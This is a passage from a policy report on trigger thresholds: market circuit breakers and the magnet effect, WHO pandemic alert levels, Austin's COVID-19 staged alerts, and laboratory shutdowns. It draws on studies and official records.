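The circuit breakers tripped for the first time on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, which by then was a fall of only 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second threshold. Because this happened in the last hour of trading, the market closed for the day.

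The market had taken about five hours to fall the first 350 points. The much faster fall after the halt is consistent with traders hurrying to sell before the second threshold closed the market. But prices might have fallen faster that afternoon anyway, and one day is too little evidence to tell. Reviewers at the time thought that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close may all have added to the selling.

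SEC staff concluded that the first trading halt of October 1997 had not been needed. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little sign that buyers were running out. They wanted halts only for falls so large and abrupt that exchanges might otherwise start closing one by one in confusion, and by that standard the first halt was the equivalent of a spurious reactor trip.

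### From percentages to the flash crash

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and made the thresholds much wider, at 10%, 20% and 30%. They still converted the percentages into points, but recalculated the points every quarter from the previous month's average.

The next failure was a crash that did not trigger a market-wide halt. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny. The fall stopped just short of the 10% threshold for the first level of halt, but even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that level did not apply after 2:30 p.m. A separate rule did pause the futures market for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall in the main futures contract.

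The exchanges responded in 2012 with the present thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. They replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, and began recalculating the thresholds daily. The first two levels now apply until 3:25 p.m. and can each halt trading only once a day. Many shares had fallen much further than the index in 2010, and a companion rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, now pauses trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast.

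The first threshold has gone from 12% to about 5%, then up to 10% and down to 7%. The exchanges widened the thresholds in response to spurious trips and narrowed them again in response to a missed one. The working group describes the latest choice as splitting the difference and admits that "surgical precision" is impossible. Two errors in more than thirty years are very little evidence for calibrating a threshold, and people still disagree about whether each was an error.

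### Calculating the index before every share has opened

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that owns the S&P 500, publishes a new value every second. At 9:30 a.m., when the market opens, many shares have not traded yet. The index uses their last price, which is usually the previous day's close, and updates as each one starts trading. The fall it shows early in the morning is therefore roughly

fall shown = share of the index that has traded × average fall in that share.

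Suppose half of the index by value has traded and is down 12%. The index shows a fall of only 6% because the other half still counts at old prices, so trading continues even if that half is about to open just as low. The fall reaches 7% only when about 58% of the index has traded. On a morning like this, old prices can only delay a halt. A reactor engineer would treat the delay as a bias and lower the setpoint to allow for it, but the exchanges use 7% from the start of trading.

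S&P reduced the problem after the disorderly opening of 24 August 2015, when exchanges halted many individual shares. It now uses trades from all exchanges, so a share that has not opened on its home exchange can still count if it has traded elsewhere.

A futures contract, or a fund that tracks the index, would react at once, because it is a single product with its own price. The working group considered both but preferred the index. A burst of orders can move one product without any change in the wider market. In December 2020, for example, the largest S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to more than $378 and fell back in less than a second. A threshold based on a single product's price would be easier to trip by accident, and probably on purpose too.

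The index is vulnerable to what reactor designers call a common-cause failure. S&P calculates it at three data centres, in New Jersey, Chicago and London, and compares the results. But one company runs all three, and the working group still considered the calculation a single point of failure. S&P said it would arrange for a separate organisation to calculate the index as well.

### The four halts of March 2020

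The 7% threshold tripped for the first time as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and then three more times in the next nine days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the index passed the threshold about one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had opened on their home exchanges. The index did not reach the second level on any of the four days.

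More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time, but part of the system still depended on a conference call, 32 years after the Brady report had asked for coordinated halts. The New York Stock Exchange opened the call as the index's fall approached 7%. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, home of the main S&P 500 futures contract, did not subscribe to the automatic messages. Its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the announcement, about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts.

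The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. It found that second-to-second movements in quoted prices soon subsided after trading resumed. For most shares, they fell to the level of other turbulent days that spring, which was still well above January's.

This is fairly weak evidence that the halts calmed the market. A halt always follows an extreme move, and extreme moves often ease by themselves. The group compared the four days with January and with other days between late February and the start of May, but it could not see how those four days would have gone without a halt. It was also judging its members' own rules, since it consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from six large trading and investment firms. Its evidence that the halts did no obvious damage is stronger.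 Every S&P 500 share had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as much trading as ordinary openings in January.

After the first halt, several people involved in an earlier review had doubted that trading should stop so soon after the opening. The reviewers considered starting the rule at 9:45 or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. They decided against both because that period is often the most volatile of the day, and because bad news could arrive at 9:29, leaving nobody time to prepare.

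The main changes were in the futures market. Before three of the halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight to their own 5% limit and could go no lower, so traders could not tell whether shares were about to open 5% or 10% down. In October 2020 the Chicago exchange widened the limit to 7%. It also began reopening futures five minutes before the end of a halt in shares, so that traders would have a futures price before shares resumed trading.

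The working group proposed no change to the thresholds for shares. The rules had been a trial since 2012, which exchanges had kept extending, according to a 2021 filing with the SEC. The group recommended making them permanent. It also wanted the most important trading firms to take part in at least one test halt a year.

### China's two thresholds

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell past both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January.

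The two thresholds were too close together. The first halt was supposed to give people time to think, but they knew that a further fall of about 2% would stop them from selling until the next day. Anyone who needed cash, or feared worse news overnight, had good reason to spend the 15 minutes preparing a sell order.

The second halt would have been likely even if nobody had rushed to sell. Suppose that after the first halt prices move at random for the rest of the session, with a standard deviation of 3%. There is about a 48% chance that the index falls another 2.1% at some point, which takes it from 5% down to 7% down. Under the American rule, the index has to fall about another 6.5% to go from 7% down to 13% down, and the chance of that is about 3%. The first Chinese halt therefore tended to lead straight to the second, and the market had little room to find a new price in between.

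Random movement would not explain why the second halt came within minutes of the reopening on both days, though. With the same volatility and a four-hour session, the chance of a 2.1% fall in ten minutes is less than one in a thousand. Volatility was higher on both days, so the true chance was too, but it seems likely that sellers were hurrying, or at least that sell orders had piled up during the halt.

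The final closure also gave investors little protection. Shanghai already stopped most shares from moving more than 10% in a day, so an index of such shares that was down 7% could fall at most about three percentage points further. The rule prevented that further fall but gave everyone a reason to sell immediately.

American exchanges had also set their thresholds too close together in 1997, when a further fall of 2.7% was enough to take the Dow from the first threshold to the second, though the gap in China was even smaller.

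### How a threshold could attract prices

The magnet effect is the idea that traders rushing to trade before a halt drive prices towards the threshold that triggers it. The economist Merton Miller suggested in 1989 that people might rush in this way if they feared being unable to close a position, according to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020).

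An investor who wants to sell today might believe that being locked in by a halt would cost 3% of the shares' value. If the chance of a halt is 10%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3%, so the investor would accept a price up to 0.3% lower to sell now. If the chance rises to 60%, the investor would accept up to 1.8% less. Sales at these lower prices bring the index closer to the threshold for a halt, so other investors think a halt is more likely and accept lower prices too. An AI laboratory that expected a limit on training might hurry to train before the limit took effect for the same reason.

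The effect should be strongest near a threshold that closes the market for the day, because being unable to trade overnight is usually worse than being unable to trade for 15 minutes. China's second threshold closed the market for the day. In the United States only the 20% threshold does, and the S&P 500 has not come near it since the exchanges adopted it.

In theory, other effects could outweigh the magnet effect. Some sellers may wait because they expect a halt to bring in buyers and improve the price. Sifat and Mohamad describe a model by Greenwald and Stein in which well-informed investors stay away when prices move too quickly for them to tell what price their orders will get. A pause could bring these investors back. But if they know a pause is coming, they may delay buying until then, which would leave fewer buyers in the meantime and push prices towards the threshold.

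*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and co-authors, finds a magnet effect in a model where nobody panics. Investors disagree about how a share will do, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. While the market is open, they can keep their debt safe by selling a little whenever the price drops. They can't do this during a halt, so they have to cut their borrowing before the price reaches the threshold, by selling to pessimists who will only buy at a lower price. The rule therefore lowers the price and makes it more volatile as the threshold gets closer, and the market is more likely to fall that far than it would be without the rule. Sifat and Mohamad count an early version of the paper among the recent breakthroughs in the theory.

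### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad note that market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have had to study individual shares or futures, under rules that vary between exchanges. Many older studies used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a halt.

Chen and co-authors found support for their model in the prices of stock-index futures. The World Federation of Exchanges reported the opposite result for shares in March 2020, in a press release about its own study. Its researchers examined individual trades and quotes around the four halts and found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just beforehand. Returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

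The federation is the exchanges' trade association, and its chief executive presented the findings as proof that the American rules were well designed. The study also cannot show how prices would have moved without a circuit breaker, because the halts stopped trading in both groups it compared. The researchers compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with similar companies just outside it and found no significant difference. This is a good test of whether membership of the index matters, for example because index funds trade those shares heavily.

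*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses that problem with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change around an event with the change over the same period in a group the event did not affect. Immediately after the market reopened, the halts made share prices more volatile and widened the gap between the prices at which dealers would buy and sell. They also increased trading and, in particular, brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. That conclusion is compatible with the initial rise in volatility, but an exchange that judged a halt by its first few minutes would decide that it had failed.

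European regulators have many more cases to study, because their rules halt trading in single shares. Guillaumie, Loiacono and co-authors studied a sample of 10,000 halts between April and December 2016 for the European Union's markets authority. According to the law firm Shearman, prices were significantly less volatile after a halt, though dealers' spreads widened. A sample that large gives much firmer averages than the four days of halts in March 2020. However, an investor locked out of one share can often sell another or trade a related product, and so has less reason to rush before a single-share halt than before a halt of the whole market.

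These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different things. The difference-in-differences and European findings concern what happens after a halt, while the magnet effect concerns what happens before one. Chen's model compares a market with a circuit breaker to one without. If the rule makes investors borrow less and pushes prices down from early in the day, a researcher who looks only at the last few minutes before a halt may find nothing unusual. Buyers may also be among the traders who hold back just before a halt, and prices can then fall quickly without aggressive selling.

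The four halts also gave researchers few chances to watch prices approach the threshold. Normal trading lasted about one second before the halt on 16 March, and four to six minutes before those on 9 and 12 March. The slide towards 7% took a couple of hours only on 18 March.

The American working group, which also found no magnet effect, noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the threshold. After the halts it kept falling past 7%, which the group took as a sign that prices were heading for a level unrelated to the threshold. The first observation counts against a strong magnet effect, but it covers only one day. The second does not really test the idea, because a 7% fall can halt trading only once a day, so after the halt traders no longer had any reason to rush to sell before the index reached 7%, and the next threshold was 13%. The group drew no conclusion about the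 20% threshold because it had no data.

A committee advising the SEC recommended in 2016 that the first threshold go back to 10%, largely because of what had happened in China. The one member who also belonged to the later working group changed position after March 2020. Both positions are defensible, because a 15-minute halt could be harmless if the market had plenty of room to fall before the next threshold, even though China's closure threshold, only two percentage points below the first halt, had done harm.

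### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea's circuit breakers have recently tripped far more often than those in the United States, which tripped on only five days between 1988 and March 2021. The Korean breakers trip when the index falls by 8%, 15% or 20% and stays below that threshold for a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The first two levels halt trading for 20 minutes and are followed by a ten-minute auction, while the third closes the market for the day.

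The first level tripped on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, in the eighth halt of the year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The tenth came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, as technology shares slumped (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

Korea also has a milder measure, called a sidecar, which suspends computerised "program" orders for five minutes. On the main market it trips when index futures move 5% and stay there for a minute. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reported that it had tripped there 43 times in 2026 by late July, or once every three or four trading days, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. Critics told Lee that investors rush to place orders before the suspension, which is the magnet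 effect again, and that a backlog of orders floods in afterwards. The United States introduced a similar rule in 1988 and dropped it in 1999.

In November the full halt came first, and the sidecar tripped at 9:34, just after the halt and its auction should have ended, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The halt may still have calmed traders. Both rules measure the fall from the previous day's close, so a market that reopens about 8% down will trip a 5% rule even if prices have stopped moving.

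The Korean figures suggest that percentage thresholds can also become outdated. They adjust when the index rises, which the old American point thresholds did not, but they don't adjust when the market becomes more volatile. If the typical daily movement doubles, a 5% threshold is only half as large relative to normal trading. One market official told Lee that frequent sidecars had made the measure less effective. An exchange could instead base its threshold on recent volatility, which would prevent many needless halts. But in a long panic the threshold would widen day by day, and the largest falls might no longer trigger a halt.

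## Epidemic alert levels

Exchanges read their indexes every second, but health agencies must judge an epidemic from figures that may be a week or more old and that depend on how many people get tested. The best-known alert scale, the six pandemic phases of the World Health Organization (WHO), measured how far a new influenza virus had spread but not how ill it made people. In 2009 WHO declared the highest phase for a virus that proved mild in most cases, and critics accused it of raising a false alarm.

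### The six phases and the 2009 declaration

WHO published this version of the phases in April 2009.

| Phase | What the virus is doing |
|---|---|
| 1 | Circulating in animals, with no reported human infections |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people |
| 3 | Causing scattered cases or small clusters, but not spreading well enough between people to sustain an outbreak |
| 4 | Spreading between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
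| 5 | Sustaining community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | Doing so in at least one more country, in a second region |

That same month, laboratories identified a new H1N1 virus in Mexico and the United States. WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later. It declared phase 6 only on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases. By mid-May the virus was already spreading in schools in Japan, which is outside WHO's Americas region, so the written condition for phase 6 was arguably met weeks before the declaration. Britain, Japan and other member states had asked WHO at its yearly meeting, the World Health Assembly, to consider severity before declaring phase 6.

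Some governments had contracts to buy vaccine that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. Journalists writing in the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had also worked for drug companies. Critics also noticed that in May 2009 WHO had changed a web page that had described pandemics as causing huge numbers of deaths.

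WHO had already asked an outside committee, chaired by US Institute of Medicine president Harvey Fineberg, to review its performance. The committee's preview in March 2011 defended WHO against the charge of overstating the threat, according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). The committee's full report, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance. The committee thought it fair to judge officials only on what they could have known at the time. Severity remained very uncertain through mid-2009, and governments had to order vaccine before it became clear.

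The committee called the alert phases needlessly complex and criticised WHO for having no consistent, understandable measure of severity. It also criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which made it harder to answer the suspicion about drug companies.

Whether phase 6 was a false alarm depends on what people thought it meant. As a description of the virus's geographic spread, it was correct and, if anything, late. It was a poor guide to how much vaccine to buy, because a mild virus and a deadly one would have reached phase 6 in the same way. The pandemic was not harmless, either. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but in a 2012 study led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Dawood and colleagues estimated that the true figure for the first year was between about 150,000 and 575,000.

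In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. Under the new system, each country assesses its own risk and decides what to do, so a WHO declaration should no longer trigger purchases by national governments. WHO later added a method for rating severity by how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it strains health services.

### An alarm with one level, then two

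The phases covered only influenza. WHO can also declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) for any disease. This power comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, could threaten other countries by spreading to them, and may need a coordinated international response. The regulations set no numerical thresholds for these criteria. WHO's director-general normally consults a committee of outside experts, then decides and issues recommendations, which governments may ignore.

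For years WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one. During the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018, its emergency committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. In January 2020 the committee split over the new coronavirus, and its members suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared an emergency a week later, but many governments did little until 11 March, when he called COVID-19 a pandemic. Think Global Health notes that the International Health Regulations did not define that word at the time.

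The World Health Assembly amended the regulations in June 2024 to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. The definition, in the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, requires a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

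- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it needs rapid, equitable and enhanced international action across the whole of government and society.

Because high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, WHO could in principle declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic begins. But the committee of January 2020 wanted a level below a PHEIC, for events that were worrying but uncertain. The new level is above that, so a director-general who hesitates to declare a PHEIC still has no milder option. The Assembly also left the thresholds vague. In *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), the draft resolution behind the amendments,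 it asked WHO to develop a way to assess risk for both levels.

### The Ebola emergency of 2026

The new definition had its first serious test on 17 May 2026. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced a PHEIC over a rare form of Ebola but said the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and two travellers had fallen ill in Uganda. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the declaration before his committee had met. No director-general had done that before, according to *WHO* (Anderson, 2026), an article for the news site Health Policy Watch. The committee met two days later and agreed that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

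By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but Kenya and Nigeria were counting down to the end of their outbreaks. Tedros had decided in August that the epidemic was still not a pandemic emergency, and he renewed the PHEIC on 18 November. WHO appears not to have declared a pandemic emergency for any disease in the fourteen months after the definition took effect.

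Confirmed cases in Congo rose more than a thousandfold without changing the alert level. This is consistent with the definition of the top level, which requires wide spread, or a high risk of it, in several countries. The 2026 virus killed about half of the people confirmed to have it, but it did not reach the top level because it stayed largely in one country. A mostly mild virus did reach that level in 2009 because it had spread worldwide. Both decisions may have been right, but a health minister can't use the alert level to judge how dangerous a disease is to someone who catches it.

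WHO partly made up for this by grading its advice by place. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives separate recommendations for countries with cases, countries that border them, and all other countries. In May WHO rated the risk very high in Congo, high in Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere. It advised neighbouring countries to investigate any cluster of unexplained deaths within 24 hours and to treat even a suspected case as an emergency. These graded recommendations are closer to a nuclear plant's emergency classes than the PHEIC is, because each group of countries has its own list of actions, though WHO still cannot compel any country to take them.

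### How old data lower the threshold

When an epidemic grows steadily, an official can calculate how early to act. Suppose the figures are *L* days old and the number of cases doubles every *T* days. By the time the official reads them, the true number has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*), so

threshold = highest tolerable level ÷ 2^(*L*/*T*).

If case figures are ten days old and cases double every three days, the current count is about ten times the reported one (2^(10/3)). An official who can tolerate 1,000 cases therefore has to act when the reported count reaches 100. The table gives this multiple for other delays.

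| Doubling time | 5-day delay | 10-day delay | 20-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |
| 7 days | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 14 days | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The delay *L* includes the age of the latest report and three further lags. Officials usually look at a seven-day average to smooth out weekends, and when cases double every three days, that average is about two and a half days behind the latest daily count. They then need time to meet and issue an order. People who caught the virus the day before the order may enter hospital ten days after it, so admissions keep rising for a while even if the order works perfectly.

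The formula is also sensitive to errors in the doubling time. If an official assumes a three-day doubling time and sets the threshold at a tenth of the tolerable level, but cases double every two days, they grow 32-fold in the ten days and peak at more than three times that level. A reactor designer would add a margin for this kind of error. Early in an epidemic, when the doubling time is least certain, the margin would have to be very large.

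A simulation can replace the formula where growth is not steady. *A hospital demand and capacity intervention approach for COVID-19 in the UK* (2020) takes a value for the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. It then searches for the highest number of hospital patients at which an intervention can begin without the later peak exceeding capacity. This threshold is expressed as a percentage of capacity, so a hospital can compare it with its own figures each day. Hospitals run out of beds if the intervention starts later than this, but starting much earlier leaves beds empty and burdens the public unnecessarily. The threshold depends on the reproduction number, which is hard to estimate until the epidemic is well under way.

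### Calculating Austin's triggers

Austin, Texas, introduced a staged COVID-19 alert system based on this sort of calculation on 13 May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues designed it with the city's health officials and hospitals, as they describe in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021). As far as they could tell, most alert systems relied on expert opinion to set their thresholds. Austin's leaders instead agreed that the system should keep hospitals from overflowing and keep the time spent under costly restrictions as short as possible.

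The model divides the area's 2.2 million people by age and medical risk, and moves each group through stages such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered, with some random variation. There are four alert levels. In a population without immunity, each infected person would infect an average of 2.29 others at the blue level, 1.87 at yellow, 1.45 at orange and 1.02 at red, when people were ordered to stay at home. The researchers estimated these figures from the city's hospital records.

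Austin's hospitals estimated that they could take 1,500 COVID-19 patients, 331 of them in intensive care. About 30% of COVID-19 patients in hospital were in intensive care by August 2020, so those beds would run out first, and the researchers chose to protect them. They then simulated many epidemics to find the triggers that kept the cost of restrictions lowest while leaving at least a 95% chance of never needing more than 331 intensive care beds. For the year from October 2020, the best triggers were to enter yellow when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions passed 10 a day, orange at 20 and red at 120.

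The big gap between 20 and 120 admissions a day makes sense if the orange level slows growth. If each person passes the virus on after about five and a half days, cases at the blue level would double roughly every four and a half days and grow about 4.5-fold during a ten-day delay. At orange, they would only about double in that time. Restrictions at 20 admissions a day therefore let the city wait much longer before a lockdown.

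Yang and colleagues ran four other policies through the same model.

| Policy | Red level begins at | Median days in red | Chance of needing more than 331 intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Yellow and red levels only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Designed to protect all 1,500 beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's rule | 60% of intensive care beds full | 39 | 38% |
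| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French-style rule led to a longer lockdown and a much greater risk of overflow than the recommended one. Intensive care patients tend to arrive later in an illness and stay for weeks, so the number of full beds rises and falls slowly. Switching to daily admissions reduced both problems. The comparison is a little unfair to France, whose real rule also used case numbers. It also favours the recommended policy, because the researchers tested that policy in the model they had used to design it.

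Slow indicators can also make restrictions swing back and forth. Officials tighten while hospital beds fill, keep tightening after infections have started to fall, then relax too far when the beds empty. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) shows mathematically that when restrictions follow the number of patients in hospital or intensive care, the system can be unstable, depending on its parameters. The Austin model limits these swings by keeping every level in place for at least 14 days, even if the level was entered by mistake.

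### What happened in Austin

Yang and colleagues report that during the following winter, Austin's planners cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200. They also lowered the triggers, but the city did not announce the new ones immediately. A red trigger reduced in proportion to the beds would have fallen from 120 admissions a day to about 72. Austin went to red on 23 December 2020.

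Austin could announce an alert level but had limited power to enforce it. For the New Year weekend, the city and the surrounding county ordered restaurants to stop serving indoors late in the evening. The state of Texas sued, and its supreme court blocked the order. The researchers' model assumed that transmission would fall to a particular level once a trigger was reached, but in practice this depended on residents choosing to follow advice that the governor's office was contesting.

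It is hard to say how well the triggers themselves worked. Austin was one of the few cities with a published indicator, updated daily, and a reason for each threshold. But nobody can observe what would have happened that winter without the system, and part of any benefit may have come from people becoming careful when they heard that the hospitals were filling.

The modelling also simplified some factors that affect false alarms. An earlier study of the same city, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, points out that an outbreak in one high-risk group, such as nursing home residents, could trigger an unnecessary lockdown of everyone else. Its triggers still worked fairly well when the assumptions about future transmission were wrong, but not if vulnerable people stopped sheltering, because many more of the infected would then need a hospital bed.

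### Counts that depend on reporting

Austin's designers chose hospital admissions because confirmed cases depended on the supply of tests as much as on the spread of the virus. The Harvard rule takes effect at 25 reported cases per 100,000 people a day, which is 550 a day in an area of 2.2 million. If testing finds one infection in ten, as the researchers assumed, that means 5,500 true infections a day. If the city doubles its testing and finds two in ten, the rule takes effect at 2,750. If the laboratories fall behind and find one in twenty, it takes effect at 11,000, so a mayor could avoid a lockdown by testing less.

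Deaths are harder to miss, but they come too late. Fatal cases of COVID-19 lasted about three weeks on average, and reporting added to the delay. If infections doubled every three days, they would have grown 128-fold in those three weeks.

In February 2022 the CDC made a change similar to Austin's for the whole United States. Its earlier county ratings used case counts and the share of tests that came back positive. The new "community levels" gave most weight to hospital admissions and the share of beds that COVID-19 patients occupied, with stricter thresholds where case counts were high. By then many people were testing at home without reporting the results, and vaccines had made infection less likely to lead to hospitalization. The change immediately put most Americans in counties where the CDC no longer recommended masks indoors.

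Critics objected that the new ratings would warn people too late. If admissions follow cases by a week and cases double every three days, cases grow about fivefold in the time lost by switching indicators. The CDC was in effect giving up warning time for a number it could trust. That was reasonable if it wanted to protect hospitals, but less so for someone at high risk who wanted to avoid infection altogether. Hospital figures also depend on reporting, and the federal rule requiring hospitals to report COVID-19 data lapsed at the end of April 2024. The government did not restore it until November.

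The indicator failed worse at the start of the 2026 Ebola epidemic, when it stayed at zero. The tests commonly used in eastern Congo were designed for the Zaire species of the virus, and the widely used GeneXpert machine cannot detect Bundibugyo, the species that was spreading. According to Naharnet's *Risk of Ebola spread is high regionally but low globally, WHO says* (2026), the virus spread for weeks after the first known death while authorities tested for the wrong one. Anderson reports that samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, the only place in the country with a suitable laboratory. WHO officials thought the outbreak had begun a couple of months before they declared the emergency.

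Testing more people with the same kit would not have helped, just as extra channels do not help a reactor when every sensor has the same defect. The useful evidence included the deaths of four health workers with symptoms that suggested a haemorrhagic fever, and clusters of deaths in several districts. Once the right test was available, eight of the first 13 samples were positive. WHO took this high share as one sign that the outbreak was much larger than the case count, and declared an emergency with ten confirmed cases in two countries. A rule requiring a set number of confirmed cases would probably have delayed the declaration.

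### Governments that moved their own thresholds

Officials who have a reliable indicator may still not follow it. In April 2020 the White House published criteria for reopening American states, including a two-week decline in cases or in the share of positive tests. Many states began to reopen within weeks without meeting them. The criteria were only guidance, and governors who did not follow them faced no penalty.

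New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, had made a firmer promise to close schools if 3% of the city's coronavirus tests over seven days were positive. The figure reached 3% in November 2020, and he closed the schools the next day. Ten days later, with the figure still above 3%, he announced that younger children would go back in December and replaced the threshold with weekly testing inside schools.

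He had a decent argument for the change. Tests in the schools had found far fewer infections than tests across the city, so the citywide figure was a poor measure of the risk in classrooms. But that evidence was accumulating before the schools closed, so the city could have revised the rule then. Families who had rearranged their lives around the number had reason to wonder whether he would keep to the next one.

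Germany tried to solve the problem by making its rule automatic. In March 2021 the federal and state governments agreed on an "emergency brake", which would bring back closures in any district where the weekly count of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days running. The states had to apply it themselves, and several softened it. Brandenburg, for example, at first set its threshold at 200. In April the federal parliament passed a law that took the choice away from them. Once a district had been above 100 for three days, the restrictions began two days later without a further decision, and they ended only after five working days below 100. The law expired at the end of June.

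## Laboratory shutdowns and research moratoria

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes usually stop work because someone has noticed a leak or a broken rule, whereas a published number triggered Germany's emergency brake. A scientist or safety officer can halt one experiment, and a regulator can close a laboratory. Governments and groups of scientists have also paused whole classes of research, and these pauses are the closest precedent for a pause on AI development. None of the four best-known pauses began when a measured quantity crossed a threshold, and researchers disagreed about which experiments several of them covered.

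### What American laboratories must report

Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola. Staff at level 4 typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sets reporting rules for work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. According to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), laboratories have 30 days to report a significant accident, illness or violation. But they must immediately report any spill at level 2 that clearly exposes someone, and any spill at level 3 or 4 that may have exposed someone.

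Separate rules cover "select agents", which are microbes and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. Laboratories that use them must register with a federal programme, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, and report any loss, release or exposure. The programme can suspend a laboratory's registration, which stops its work with all select agents.

After a problem is reported, someone still has to decide to stop the experiment, and often that person works inside the institution. In February 2009 the commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, suspended its select agent research because of problems with the inventory, according to FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. Staff then counted the stock and found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in the database.

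Regulators also depend on laboratories understanding what they have to report. In 2007 the CDC sent 18 investigators to Texas A&M University, where officials said they had thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure (CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). Most exposures don't make anyone ill, so under that reading regulators would not have learned of most of them.

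### The Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, 2018–2020

The steam plant that sterilised the Army institute's wastewater failed in May 2018. The institute suspended some of its own work on 30 May, and the regulators suspended at least part of its registration on 28 June, according to CDC inspection records. In its reply to the inspectors, the institute mentioned a pump that was already leaking in June 2015.

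The institute switched to treating its wastewater with bleach. A spokeswoman told Research Professional News that the new system had made work in the containment laboratories much more complicated. In March 2019 CDC inspectors found that staff had tested the system before using it but had no way to check that it was still working. They were not checking whether the bleach kept its strength during up to ten days of storage or whether the pump still delivered the right amount, so a fault could have gone unnoticed, as it could in a reactor trip channel that nobody tests.

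The inspectors graded their findings that year as serious, moderate or low.

| Grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Serious | A worker repeatedly leaned into a room of infected monkeys without a respirator; staff propped open a door while removing infectious waste |
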